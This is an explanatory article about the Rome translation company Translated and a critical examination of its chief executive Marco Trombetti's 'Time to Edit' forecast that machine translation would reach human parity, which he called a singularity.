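# Marco Trombetti, Translated and the "Time to Edit" forecast of a translation singularity

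## Translated, its founders and its technology

In 2022 Marco Trombetti, chief executive of the Rome translation company Translated, forecast that within several years a professional translator would need no more time to check a machine's translation than a colleague's. He called that point "singularity", which usually means the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The company's press release, which MultiLingual ran as *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT* (2022), defined the word as the time when AI equals human intelligence. Headlines such as PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence* followed.

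### The founders

Trombetti, born in 1976, is a computer scientist with a background in physics. Stracquadanio, in *Marco Trombetti on blending AI with human expertise in translations*, lists digital mapping, information retrieval and machine learning among the fields he has worked in. He and his wife, Isabelle Andrieu, a linguist and translator, founded Translated in 1999. In *Marco Trombetti*, he told MultiLingual that it was one of the first translation services to run purely on the internet. He is its chief executive. Andrieu chaired the company when it took its first outside investors, according to the trade news site Slator (2021).

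In 2007 the couple opened Pi Campus, one of the first startup incubators around Rome. It invests Translated's profits in young AI companies. Andrieu told Rasmusson in a 2026 interview, *Isabelle Andrieu*, that it has since grown into a venture firm with more than 60 investments. She now runs Pi School, an offshoot in which AI specialists build working systems for companies on short deadlines.

On 28 May 2026 the President of Italy named Trombetti one of 25 new Cavalieri del Lavoro, or Knights of Labour. The honour dates from 1901 and goes to entrepreneurs. According to the federation of its holders, the main requirements are at least twenty years of running a business on one's own responsibility and a substantial contribution to growth and innovation (Cavalieri del Lavoro, 2026). The honour recognises his business record, so it is not evidence that his forecast is right.

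### How the business works

Translated sells human translation, machine translation, and machine translation corrected by people. Freelancers do the human work, and a system called T-Rank assigns the jobs. According to *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, the company's account of the 2022 forecast, T-Rank compares candidates on more than 30 factors, including past quality, punctuality, availability and how well a translator's résumé fits the text. It draws on records of over 500,000 freelancers, which includes everyone who had worked for the company in two decades. Translated (2021) had put its network of engaged linguists at 200,000.

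For most of its history the company relied on tens of thousands of small clients who found it through search engines, and it employed no salespeople until 2019. It then set up a sales team in the United States for large accounts. Its customers include Airbnb, Google and Uber, and Andrieu mentions Nike as a current project. The federation puts the total number of customers above 400,000, while Trombetti put it above 500,000 in a 2026 interview, Pulse 2.0's *Translated*. In 2026 the company also began providing live translation of Mass at St. Peter's Basilica in 60 languages, which visitors follow on their phones.

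Translated differs from an ordinary agency in how it uses its translators' corrections. Software drafts a translation, a professional corrects it, and Translated keeps both versions as training data for the next model. Trombetti told MultiLingual that for twenty years his competitors had relied on bigger models and more data, while his company had professionals generate better data in the course of paid work. Andrieu argues that a rival would need years of production to collect the same kind of data. Her argument is plausible, because the web has many finished translations but rarely includes the rejected draft alongside the version a professional preferred.

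The arrangement also affects pay. In a keynote reported by Slator, Trombetti said that a translator who becomes 50% faster earns 25% more per hour. If "50% faster" means translating 50% more words per hour, pay per word falls by a sixth, and the company and its customers share that saving. Andrieu says that translators who took up AI tools early have raised their revenues up to fourfold in seven years, but that figure is a maximum and she gives no average.

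Large companies manage their texts through TranslationOS, a platform that divides work between AI and professional translators according to the value of the content. Andrieu says AI handles a growing share of her customers' translation, and their spending on professionals also continues to rise.

### From translation memories to large language models

Machine translation (MT) is the translation of text by software. Professional translators usually use it inside an editing program, which splits a document into segments, mostly sentences, and shows a suggested translation beside each one. If someone has already translated the same sentence or a similar one, the suggestion can come from a translation memory, a store of earlier translations paired with their source texts. If the memory has no match, an MT engine supplies a draft. Checking and correcting that draft is called post-editing.

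Translation engines have changed several times since Translated opened. At first, they used linguistic rules written by hand. Statistical MT instead uses large collections of translated text to work out which words and phrases tend to correspond, then picks a likely combination. Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) dates this method to 2006. Neural networks took over from 2014. A neural system turns the source sentence into numbers and generates the translation from them word by word, which produces much smoother prose. The transformer, a network design introduced in 2017, lets the system weigh each word against the others in a passage, so that something several sentences back can settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are transformers trained on enormous amounts of text to predict text. Developers have specialised them for translation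 since 2022.

Matecat, the translators' editing software, dates from the period of statistical machine translation. It began in November 2011 as a three-year research project with more than €2.5 million of EU money. Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research centre in Trento, led the consortium, which also included Translated, the University of Edinburgh and the Université du Maine. The software came out as open source in 2014.

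Matecat records how long a translator keeps each segment open and stores both the suggestion and the final text. These logs were first used to study translators' productivity. They are also the source of Time to Edit (TTE), the seconds of post-editing per source word, on which Trombetti based his forecast. Translators could choose their engine, and for several years the data came from Google's systems, first statistical and then neural. Translated's own engine, ModernMT, became available in 2018, and almost all translators soon chose it.

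ModernMT began as a separate company and later merged into Translated, as MultiLingual's *Translated announces merger with ModernMT* reported. Andrieu dates the system to 2017. Trombetti has said 2012, which fits the early research on adaptation better than the product. Adaptation is its distinctive feature. A conventional engine repeats a mistake until its developers retrain it, whereas ModernMT adjusts its later suggestions as soon as a translator makes a correction. Trombetti gives the example of a company website, where an editor fixes an error on one page and the correction spreads to the others without retraining. ModernMT also uses the text around a segment to choose between possible meanings. Airbnb relied heavily on ModernMT when it built its own translation feature.

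Translated launched Lara, its language model for translation, on 4 November 2024. The company reported 1.2 million hours of training on Nvidia's graphics processors in *The Power of Languages* (2024). The training material included 25 million professional translations, along with errors, corrections and the translators' reasons for disagreeing, according to Startupbusiness' *Meet Lara, Translated's artificial intelligence for translations*. Lara works on the whole document and accepts instructions about style. It can also explain its word choices or ask the user about ambiguous passages.

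Trombetti told Startupbusiness that a model that only translates could be a hundred times smaller than the largest general models and still translate perfectly, so his company would not have to spend billions as the big laboratories do. Before launching Lara, Translated had sold its systems mainly to large firms, many of them Californian. With Lara, it began selling to individuals.

Lara V2, released in mid-2025, let users upload glossaries and translation memories and added 18 regional variants, such as Canadian French and Hong Kong Chinese, according to the company's *Introducing Lara V2*. Lara Think, a reasoning model, followed in November 2025. Translated announced Lara 3 on 30 July 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners. It became generally available on 16 October, and a reasoning version followed a day later, according to Lara Translate's release log, *What's New?* (2026).

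Lara 3 was trained differently from its predecessors. Earlier systems learned to reproduce one human translation of each sentence, although most sentences have several good ones. Translated kept that stage and added another, which it calls "learning by doing". The model generates several translations of the same sentence, an automatic judge scores them, down to whether a single word is right in its context, and training strengthens the choices that scored well. This cycle runs millions of times before any customer uses the model. Translated built the judge from the work of professional reviewers, so their corrections, once used only as examples to copy, now also determine how translations are scored. A model trained this way can produce better translations than those in its data, but it will also learn the judge's mistakes.

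### DVPS

Translated also leads DVPS, an EU-funded research project on AI that learns from text, images and sensor data together. The initials stand for *Diversibus Viis Plurima Solvo*, roughly "by different paths I solve many things". The company announced the project in *Introducing DVPS* (28 May 2025), with €29 million of funding, 20 partners in nine countries and a founding team of 70 scientists. The partners include Oxford, ETH Zurich, the Alan Turing Institute, the founders' Pi School and Fondazione Bruno Kessler, which also worked on Matecat.

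The partners want to build multimodal foundation models, which take in several kinds of data and which developers can adapt to many tasks. The test case for translation is a noisy room with several people talking, where a listener works out whom to follow partly by looking at faces. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists cardiology and geo-intelligence as further fields in *Unlocking the power of multimodal AI*, plus two "surprise domains" to challenge the project's starting assumptions. The planned results include AutoDVPS, a toolkit that automates the design of such models, and DVPSBench, a set of tests for comparing them.

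### Money and interests

The founders financed Translated themselves until June 2021, when the Paris investment firm Ardian led a USD 30 million funding round and contributed USD 25 million of it. Ardian took a seat on the board but, Trombetti said, no part in operations. The company was already profitable. Trombetti told Slator that it had made USD 10 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in 2020, on revenue of USD 42 million. About half of that revenue came from the United States. Slator reported revenue of USD 51 million for 2021.

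The latest revenue figure for Translated comes from the 2025 edition of *Top 100 LSPs*, a ranking of language service providers by the market research firm CSA Research. It placed the company 18th in the world, with revenue of USD 72.93 million and 187 full-time staff. Each edition appears to use the previous year's revenue, so the figure is probably for 2024. Translated is absent from the 2026 ranking. The federation's profile of May 2026 lists 170 employees, one office in Rome and three data centres in Italy and the United States.

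CSA Research puts Translated's 2020 revenue at USD 38.41 million, lower than the figure Trombetti gave. By CSA's figures alone, revenue grew by about 17% a year from 2020 to 2024. That is healthy growth, but it is below the 31.8% average that Trombetti reported in 2021 for the previous fifteen years and hoped to sustain for another ten.

The idea behind the forecast was already one of Trombetti's reasons for raising money. When Slator asked why he had accepted outside investors after more than twenty years, he said the company could now predict when a machine would translate as well as the best professionals, almost instantly and almost for free. At the time, he estimated that this would happen between 2030 and 2035, and he wanted the money to make it happen sooner.

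Translated sells both machine and human translation, and the forecast helps it market both. The claim that machines nearly match professionals gives customers a reason to buy Lara. Alongside the forecast, the company predicted at least ten times more demand for professional translation and a hundred times more for MT, which is welcome news for the freelancers it depends on. This commercial interest matters more because outsiders can't check the trend. Matecat's code is public, but only Translated holds the records of the more than two billion edits behind the forecast, and it decided which of them to count.

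## The Time to Edit measure and the 2022 forecast

### How the measure works

Translated calculates Time to Edit (TTE) for each segment that a translator post-edits:

TTE = seconds spent post-editing ÷ number of source words

If a translator takes 50 seconds to correct a 20-word sentence, the TTE is 2.5 seconds per word. That time includes reading and thinking as well as typing. Trombetti explained on Slator's podcast (2022) that if the translator returns to the sentence later, Matecat adds the extra seconds. Some sentences are much harder than others, so Translated averages TTE over very large numbers of them.

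The company settled on TTE in 2011. *Measuring User Productivity in Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation* (Federico, Cattelan and Trombetti, 2012) describes an early trial of the measure, in which twelve professionals translated legal and computing texts from English into Italian or German. For half of the documents they had only a translation memory. For the other half they also received suggestions from Google Translate, and they saved 27% of their time on average.

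Academic researchers use the same unit. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) measured seconds per source word as 18 professionals translated the same English texts into six languages, both from scratch and by post-editing.

### Why time instead of edits or scores

The usual alternatives to TTE compare texts and don't measure editing time. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn the machine translation into the corrected version. BLEU, long the standard automatic score, counts how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human reference translation. COMET is a neural network that predicts the rating a human judge would give.

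In the 2012 trial, counting edits would have greatly overstated the time saved. For Italian legal texts, Google's suggestions reduced the share of words that translators had to change by 78.5%, but reduced the time by only 44.8%. For German computing texts, the reductions were 55.5% and 15.4%.

Trombetti gives two reasons for the difference. A translator may think for a long time before changing a single character. Two machine translations may also both be acceptable without edits, but one may take much longer to approve because it is so awkward. *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort* (Koponen, Aziz and colleagues, 2012) proposed measuring time on similar grounds, because some errors take more mental effort to fix than others and edit distance can't fully capture this.

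He also argues that comparing machine translations with a reference, as BLEU does, was enough to rank them when they were bad, but is too coarse to pick up the differences between today's good systems. A better model can therefore get a lower score. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) independently supports part of this. Post-editors in the study corrected English–Czech output from 13 systems. Each additional BLEU point went with 0.044 seconds more editing per word across all 13 systems, but 0.514 seconds less among the best eight. The researchers warn against taking either slope as a rule, and conclude that BLEU does not reliably predict editing time.

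Translation companies also have a commercial reason to track TTE. Customers pay by the word, and the cost of producing each word depends mostly on a professional's time, so TTE comes close to measuring the cost a company wants to reduce.

### The data and the filters

The forecast is based on more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers working in Matecat. The texts range from literature to technical documents and include speech transcripts, which machines still handled badly. Trombetti told Slator about 10,000 people had produced 90% of the data. He also said the data includes work by translators who use Matecat for free, as well as jobs for Translated's customers.

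Google's statistical system supplied the suggestions in 2015 and 2016, before its neural system and then ModernMT took over. Translated did not count every sentence. It kept only:

- completed jobs that translators had delivered at a high level of quality
- sentences with a machine suggestion and no match in a translation memory
- jobs into English, French, German, Spanish, Italian or Portuguese, for which there is plenty of training data and MT already worked well

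From these it removed:

- sentences that the translator left unchanged, which in the company's view give no information about editing time
- sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, because the translator had probably been interrupted or the text was unusually complex
- adaptation between variants of one language, such as British to American English
- jobs for large customers, whose customised engines and memories make editing much faster than average

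Most of these choices have a sensible purpose. Sarti and colleagues found that translating from scratch into Italian or Ukrainian took roughly twice as long as into Turkish, so an average over a changing set of languages could move even if MT quality stayed the same. Leaving out the large customers also makes the average look worse. Some time limit is necessary too, because the recorded time can include time not spent translating. Zouhar and colleagues recorded a maximum of 1,482 seconds for a single word. They capped thinking time at 10 seconds per word and cautioned that the choice of filter significantly affects the result. The 2012 trial used a looser limit of 30 seconds and also dropped anything below half a second.

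Editing times could also have fallen without any improvement in MT if Matecat had become easier to use or translators had become less careful. Translated considers both effects negligible. It points out that the time translators need to approve a perfect translation stayed stable, and this should have fallen too if Matecat had become easier to use. This is a useful check, although it would miss new features that help only with making corrections.

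Translated counts the linguistic errors in each thousand translated words, a measure it calls Errors per Thousand (EPT). It reports that the EPT of delivered translations did not change significantly over the period. Raw machine output had an EPT of about 50 in 2022. One professional reduced it to about 10, and a second reviewer reduced it to 5.

### The straight line

Translators took about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and about 2 in 2022. Translated found the decline "surprisingly linear". It had expected a sudden drop with each new kind of engine, and attributes the smooth decline to translators switching engines when they chose to.

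The target is 1 second per word, about how long a translator takes to read and approve a translation that needs no changes. Trombetti had used the same reasoning in an earlier interview, TAUS's *Either we change the way we do translation*, but with edits instead of seconds. He said that translators had changed 47% of a machine-translated sentence in 2002 and were now changing 21%. The goal was not zero, because they also changed about 11% when reviewing perfect matches from a translation memory.

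One second per word is a demanding target, since a colleague's translation usually needs some correction. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, Czech post-editors took 3.17 seconds per word to edit human translations.

Editing time fell by 1.5 seconds in seven years, or about 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, the further one-second drop needed to reach the target would take 4.7 years, until about 2027. The projected date is sensitive to rounding, however. If the 2022 average was really 2.2 seconds, the same calculation gives 6.5 years and a date around 2029. This may be why the company's statements range from five to six years.

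The shape of the line matters more. If editing time per word falls by the same number of seconds each year, output rises by more each year: about 1,030 words an hour at 3.5 seconds, 1,800 at 2 seconds and 3,600 at 1 second. Productivity rose by 75% in the first seven years and would have to double in the next five. If editing time instead falls by a constant percentage each year, the same two endpoints imply a decline of 7.7% a year, and it would reach one second in about 2031. Halfway through the first seven years, the two curves are only a tenth of a second apart, so they would be hard to tell apart by eye on a chart.

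Trombetti told MultiLingual that the trend made him think the singularity would come quite soon, but that approaching it might become more complex and take more years.

### Why progress might be linear

Translated's explanation is that the resources needed for each further step towards human quality grow exponentially, but so do the resources available, so progress is linear. Suppose that shortening editing time by *p* seconds takes resources of R₀e^(kp), where *k* expresses how quickly the difficulty rises, and that the resources available after *t* years are R₀e^(gt), where *g* is their growth rate. Setting the two equal gives p = (g/k)t.

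The company names three resources. It says that computing power doubles every two years, which makes it about 11 times larger after seven years. The number of words translated grows by 6.2% a year, or about 50% over the same period. Algorithms became 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2019. This last figure comes from OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) and is for image recognition. It means that training a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012. Translation algorithms may have improved at a similar pace, but the figure does not cover them.

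Translated calls this an initial hypothesis and has not estimated *k*. Without that number, the explanation fits a straight line of any slope. Under this hypothesis, the forecast line would flatten if resources grew more slowly or the remaining errors proved harder than expected. Trombetti already saw a limit in one resource. He told Slator that data from the web could no longer improve MT, which was why his company needed corrections from professionals.

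### What would count as translation singularity

Trombetti's full definition of translation singularity has three parts, which Wooten, in *Human Translation Skills Needed Today and After the Singularity*, took from the talk at the 2022 conference of the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas (AMTA):

- the machine delivers the translation within 500 milliseconds
- it costs less than a thousandth of what a human translation costs
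- editing it takes a professional no longer than editing a human translation

The first two conditions rule out a machine that translates well but is impractical. Trombetti said that his company could already build a much larger model that would beat humans in some uses, but it would cost ten times as much as a human translator and nobody would pay for it. By his figures, existing MT already met the cost condition. It cost tens of dollars per megabyte of text, while human translation cost 10 to 20 cents per word, or around a thousand times as much for the same text.

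For internal use, the company replaces the third condition with fewer than five minor errors per thousand words, the level a translator and a reviewer achieve together. This is a higher standard than matching one colleague. It also makes the remaining gap look larger, because MT had to reduce editing time from 2 seconds to 1 but errors from about 50 to fewer than 5.

### From a long path to "really close"

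Trombetti presented the trend in June 2022 at the online conference SlatorCon Remote. The chart already showed a fall from 3.5 seconds to 2, with 1 second as the goal. According to Slator (2022), he said the journey to singularity was real but would be long, because translation models had the computing capacity of a mouse's brain and trained on about a billion words, compared with an estimated trillion that people take in through all their senses. Even the best model, he said, learned ten times less from its data than a human does.

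In September he showed the data to MT specialists in Orlando. AMTA's *The 15th Conference of the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas* (2022) lists him as keynote speaker for the MT users and providers track. The full report followed in December. In the accompanying release, *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI*, Translated expected parity in about six years if progress continued at the same rate. On Slator's podcast that month, Trombetti rejected the idea that post-editing had plateaued and said productivity could double in the next five years or so.

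By January 2023 Trombetti was calling singularity "really close". In TNW's *AI translation firm unveils 'world-first' timeline to singularity* (2023), he expected it within the decade. The change since June is hard to attribute to the measurements, because he quoted the same figures both times. In June, though, he was also talking about the larger problem of getting machines to learn language as people do, and a machine could meet his definition of singularity without solving that problem.

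Trombetti told TNW that the forecast applied only to the top ten languages and to texts of average complexity. He said machines had already reached the goal in a few languages and specialised fields, but might never reach it in some rare ones. In *The Great Gap*, Warner put the crossing of the one-second line at around 2028, though Silvio Gulizia, Translated's head of content, told him it could also be 2027 or 2029. Trombetti expected it much later for languages with little training data, such as Nepali and Swahili. Kirti Vashee, who promotes the company's technology, was more guarded, writing in Translated's *The march towards AI singularity and why it matters* that parity "MAY be possible" within the decade.

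### Translation as a guide to general AI

Trombetti presented these figures as evidence about AI in general. His first argument is that translation needs more than a knowledge of words. Translating "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" into French requires choosing a masculine pronoun if "it" is the trophy or a feminine one if "it" is the suitcase. Choosing correctly takes some idea of how objects fit into each other. Translated concludes that translation requires an accurate model of reality, more so than any other narrow task. Vashee calls problems of this kind "AI-complete" and treats progress on them as progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do.

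In its December release, Translated says many AI researchers believe that solving translation is equivalent to producing AGI. In the report, the company makes the weaker claim that they call it "the closest thing" to AGI. Translated doesn't name the researchers in either text.

His second argument is historical. The translation industry adopted AI early, and several methods that were later used more widely began there. Google researchers introduced the transformer as a translation system in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. Trombetti therefore calls MT a good predictor of what comes next in AI. This argument holds if advances in translation tend to come first, as the transformer did, even if translation isn't equivalent to general intelligence.

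He also contrasts his method with that of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the technological singularity. As Trombetti describes it, Kurzweil works out how much computing power and data a human-level machine would need and then estimates when they will be available. Trombetti says he doesn't know what is needed, and instead measures how quickly the gap between machine and human translation is closing and extrapolates the trend.

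### The forecast for demand

Translated expected MT of this quality to create work for professionals. In its report, the company predicted that requests for professional translation would "soon" rise tenfold and demand for MT a hundredfold. In its statement (Translated, 2022), it linked both increases to reaching singularity. It based the numbers on the growing demand and falling costs it had observed, but showed no calculation, so they are better read as orders of magnitude than as estimates.

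The reasoning is that cheaper translation lets companies reach new customers, whose business generates texts important enough to need a professional translator. Trombetti told TNW that all his customers who used MT on a large scale were also spending more on human translation. He also expected competition for the best translators, because developers need them to train models and correct the models' mistakes. He expected other translators to move into cultural mediation, adapting a text's tone and references to its readers.

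Even if both predictions came true, professionals' share of all translation would fall to roughly a tenth of what it was before. Airbnb was an early example. By Trombetti's account, humans translated only 1% of its content in 2022, yet its translation contract was still one of the largest in the industry.

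## Whether editing time shows human quality, and whether that would be a singularity

In his forecast, Trombetti treats falling editing time as progress towards human quality, and human-quality translation as a kind of singularity. Both assumptions are disputable.

### What the one-second line marks

In his spoken definition, Trombetti compares a machine's translation with a colleague's, but the one-second line on his chart marks a stricter standard, a translation that needs no correction. Professionals don't reliably meet that standard. By Translated's count, a reviewer corrects about five errors in every thousand words of a colleague's work, which takes longer than approving perfect text.

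The company's written report avoids the contradiction by comparing machine output only with colleagues' translations that need no editing. This makes the target consistent but sets the standard at perfection instead of ordinary human quality.

The choice can move the date by years. If reviewing a colleague's draft took 1.4 seconds per word and the straight line held, editing time for machine output would match that in about 2025, two years before it fell to one second. The real figure could be higher, since the Czech post-editors mentioned earlier needed more than three seconds per word for human translations. Translated's reviewers routinely check colleagues' work, so the company could probably measure this time, but its report doesn't give a figure.

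### What the filters hide

The data have a similar problem. The target describes sentences that need no edits, yet Translated drops every sentence that its translators left unedited. Suppose edited sentences take 2.5 seconds per word, unedited ones take 1, and both kinds are equally long. Then MT improves, and the share of unedited sentences rises from 10% to 50%:

- before: 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.35 seconds per word
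- after: 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.75 seconds per word

The true average falls by a quarter, while the filtered TTE stays at 2.5.

Filtered TTE can rise even when MT improves. Suppose that in a sample of 100 sentences, half have small mistakes that take 1.5 seconds per word to fix and half have serious ones that take 3.5, for an average of 2.5. If a new engine gets 30 of the easier sentences right, cutting their time to 1 second per word, the average over all 100 sentences drops to 2.35, but the average over the 70 that still need editing rises to 2.93. The ten-second limit can have the same effect, because a sentence that improves from 12 seconds per word to 8 enters the sample and raises the average.

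Both filters can therefore hide progress, which makes the reported fall harder to dismiss. They also make one second an odd endpoint, because filtered TTE covers only the sentences that translators chose to change, however good MT becomes.

Translated replies that it needed the filters to compare different years. This has some merit, because an unedited sentence is hard to interpret. A translator may leave a sentence alone because it is good, because it is good enough, or because their attention lapsed. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found the choice to leave machine output unedited "highly subjective". The unedited share also varies by language. In DivEMT, an earlier six-language study by Sarti and colleagues, translators accepted roughly 25% of Google Translate's sentences unchanged in Dutch and Italian, but only about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Still, Translated could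 publish the unedited share next to the filtered average so readers could judge both.

### Who edits, and under what conditions

DivEMT also shows how much editing time can vary when the texts and the engine stay the same. Three professionals per language worked on 112 short documents, with drafts from Google Translate or mBART-50, an open-source system. The table gives the speeds Sarti and colleagues measured, with the last column converted to TTE's unit.

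| Target language | From scratch (words per minute) | Correcting Google Translate (words per minute) | Correcting Google Translate (seconds per word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 13.6 | 28.7 | 2.1 |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 25.5 | 2.4 |
| Arabic | 13.1 | 21.7 | 2.8 |
| Italian | 8.8 | 18.6 | 3.2 |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 12.3 | 4.9 |

The gap between Dutch and Ukrainian is almost twice the improvement that Translated reported over seven years. With three translators per language, some of that gap comes from differences between individual translators. But the same study also supports the measure, because editing time responds to the quality of the machine. Google's system had better automatic scores than mBART-50, and translators corrected its drafts faster in all six languages.

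In QE4PE, Sarti and colleagues timed 24 professionals as they corrected translations of the same biomedical abstracts and social media posts, 12 into Italian and 12 into Dutch. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it took account of who the translator was and which sentence they were editing, and 41% without those two factors. Translators who were fast in a trial round stayed fast later. Imminent, Translated's research centre, paid for the data collection, and Translated recruited some of the translators.

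Translated relies on the size of its sample to deal with such variation. Averaging billions of edits cancels out random differences, but not a gradual change in who does the work. If fast translators take 1.5 seconds per word and slow ones 3, and the fast group's share of the work grows from a third to two-thirds, the average falls from 2.5 seconds to 2 with no change in MT, which is a third of the reported decline. Such a shift is plausible because Translated's software ranks translators by performance and punctuality, and its freelancers gained years of practice in post-editing. A shift towards easier texts would also lower the average.

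Editing tools can also affect editing time. QE4PE tested one feature, highlights on words that were probably wrong. Two-thirds of the translators who used highlights worked up to twice as slowly with them on biomedical texts, and the same proportion worked up to three times as fast on social media posts. Translated considers the effect of changes in Matecat negligible, because the time needed to approve a perfect translation stayed stable. That check could miss the effect of a feature that changes how people correct errors.

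Pay may also affect editing time, because translators paid by the word earn more per hour when they work faster, and a lower rate gives them more reason to hurry. The company's reply that the number of errors in delivered work has stayed stable is stronger here. QE4PE also supports this reply, since its faster translators improved the texts about as much as the slower ones.

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares three systems and two groups of post-editors, and reports that the professional translators delivered worse texts when they started from worse drafts. If that holds at Translated, better drafts should have led to fewer errors in the finished work, but the error count stayed stable. Translators may instead have used the better drafts to save time. The fall in TTE would still reflect better MT, but its size would depend partly on how much care translators chose to take.

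Editing time also doesn't reflect the errors that translators miss. The QE4PE team planted 13 serious mistakes in the machine translations. One said that a medical study had found significant differences when it had found none, and fewer than half of the translators corrected it. A missed error makes a translation look quick to edit. If the translator changes nothing else in the sentence, Translated's filter removes the sentence from the data.

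Christopher Kurz, head of translation management at the German company ENERCON, made a related objection in Warner's feature. He said that readable machine translations are not necessarily right, and that the industry should judge them by the standards it applies to people, including whether they follow a client's style guide. TTE partly reflects those standards, because a professional who has to meet them will spend time fixing whatever falls short in the machine translation.

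Automatic scores would be no more reliable than editing time. In QE4PE, a leading metric showed almost no benefit from post-editing the biomedical texts, although professional annotators saw large improvements. A better test would have the same group of today's translators correct output from the engines of 2015, 2018 and 2022 on the same texts, without knowing which engine produced it. Failing that, Translated could release anonymised logs, as the researchers did for both DivEMT and QE4PE.

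### Parity with which human?

Announcements of human-level translation have a poor record. In 1954 the researchers behind the Georgetown–IBM demonstration, the first public showing of MT, thought they needed at most five years to perfect translation from Russian. In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its Chinese–English translation had reached human parity, meaning there was no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to machine and human translations. When researchers at the University of Zurich showed evaluators whole documents instead of isolated sentences, the preference for the machine fell from 50% to 37%, as Warner recounts. TTE is less prone to this mistake because its data come from people preparing real texts for delivery.

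By early 2023 people in the industry disagreed about whether MT had already reached parity. Konstantin Dranch, co-founder of the MT consultancy Custom.MT, told Warner that it had, but only for a few major languages. Kurz thought parity was still far off.

Much of the difficulty in comparing machine and human translation comes from the human translators and evaluators. According to Slator's summary, Tom Kocmi, a researcher at the AI company Cohere, called claims of human parity unreliable in a 2025 discussion of the latest results from WMT, the annual conference that compares MT systems on new texts. The human translators in these tests get tired, work under time pressure and may not start from a machine draft. Alon Lavie of Carnegie Mellon University added that different human evaluators overlook different errors.

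Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined the human translations that WMT uses as references. The references ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three pairs in 2024. That year, the Japanese–Chinese reference ranked second, the English–Spanish one eighth, and the two English–German ones sixth and ninth. Depending on the language pair and year, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error.

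How the human translators worked also matters. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that an automatic metric gave post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and human translations from scratch 13.3. The metric's developers left open whether human judges would agree.

People still clearly outperform machines on difficult texts. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples that current systems fail on, each with checks that a good translation must pass. On a subset of 911 texts, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed all the checks about 40% of the time, and Translated's Lara about 2%. Human translations passed at least 90%. These scores don't represent typical text, because contributors could submit an example only if nearly all the systems they tried had failed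 on it. The person who wrote the checks also wrote the human translation. When other people rated a sample without seeing the checks, the human versions led Gemini's by only 81 points to 77.

Machine translation (MT) probably matches a single translator working under pressure on much ordinary text in major languages, but falls well short of a careful translator on hard text. Trombetti's spoken definition uses a colleague's draft as the standard, which is closer to the easier of these two tests. MT may have met that standard in some languages while the average editing time on his chart was still well above one second per word.

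### From parity to "singularity"

Matching the quality of human translation is usually called human parity. A singularity is a much larger idea. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

The usual mechanism for a singularity is feedback, in which AI builds better AI, which speeds up the next round. A translation engine can reach one second of editing per word without being able to design its successor or do any of the other work that AGI implies. On the chart, editing time falls by the same amount each year, which isn't runaway progress, and it can't fall far below the time a person needs to read.

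Journalists questioned the link between machine translation and a singularity. TNW called singularity a vague concept and Trombetti's definition questionable, though it accepted machine translation as "a compelling barometer for AI progress". PC Gamer took the announcement to be about the technological singularity and doubted that improvements in language models could predict one. Futurism thought it natural for a translation company to measure AI by translation, but was not convinced that one number could support a forecast of a singularity by 2030. It also cited Popular Mechanics' caution that researchers disagree about what would count as a singularity or as AGI.

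Trombetti drew the distinction himself. His company's press release used the broad meaning, but he told MultiLingual that his "language singularity" was about professionals' preferences. In the same interview he also expected very broad effects. He said people have so far created wealth with their time, but after the singularity wealth will depend on the energy they put into machines. That could describe the translation business after parity, but it would apply to the whole economy only if machines could do the other jobs too.

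Wooten, a co-founder of the language company AccuLing, defended the narrow definition as clear and useful. In his view, the machine replaces the translator only in the first step, drafting. People would still prepare source texts, choose training data, write glossaries, train post-editors and check that the result serves its purpose. He listed more than 20 such skills and accepted that progress elsewhere in AI might automate some of them. His defence works for a translation company planning its staff, but it does not support the larger claim, because he set aside definitions involving AGI as a separate subject.

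### Does translation predict the rest of AI?

Trombetti's claim that MT shows what comes next in AI doesn't depend on the word. His best example, the transformer, dates from 2017.

Since then the order has largely reversed. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Translated launched its own language model for translation two years later. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and Lara Think followed in November 2025. The results Zouhar and colleagues published in September 2026 fit the same pattern. General-purpose models took the top places, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came second at roughly a third of the examples. TranslateGemma, an open model specialised in translation, stayed below 10%. The choice of examples can't explain the lead, because contributors saw the two leading models' answers, but not Lara's, while searching for failures. The Lara version tested was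 probably older than Lara 3, which reached the public only in October. Still, translation now seems to get new methods from general AI more often than it supplies them.

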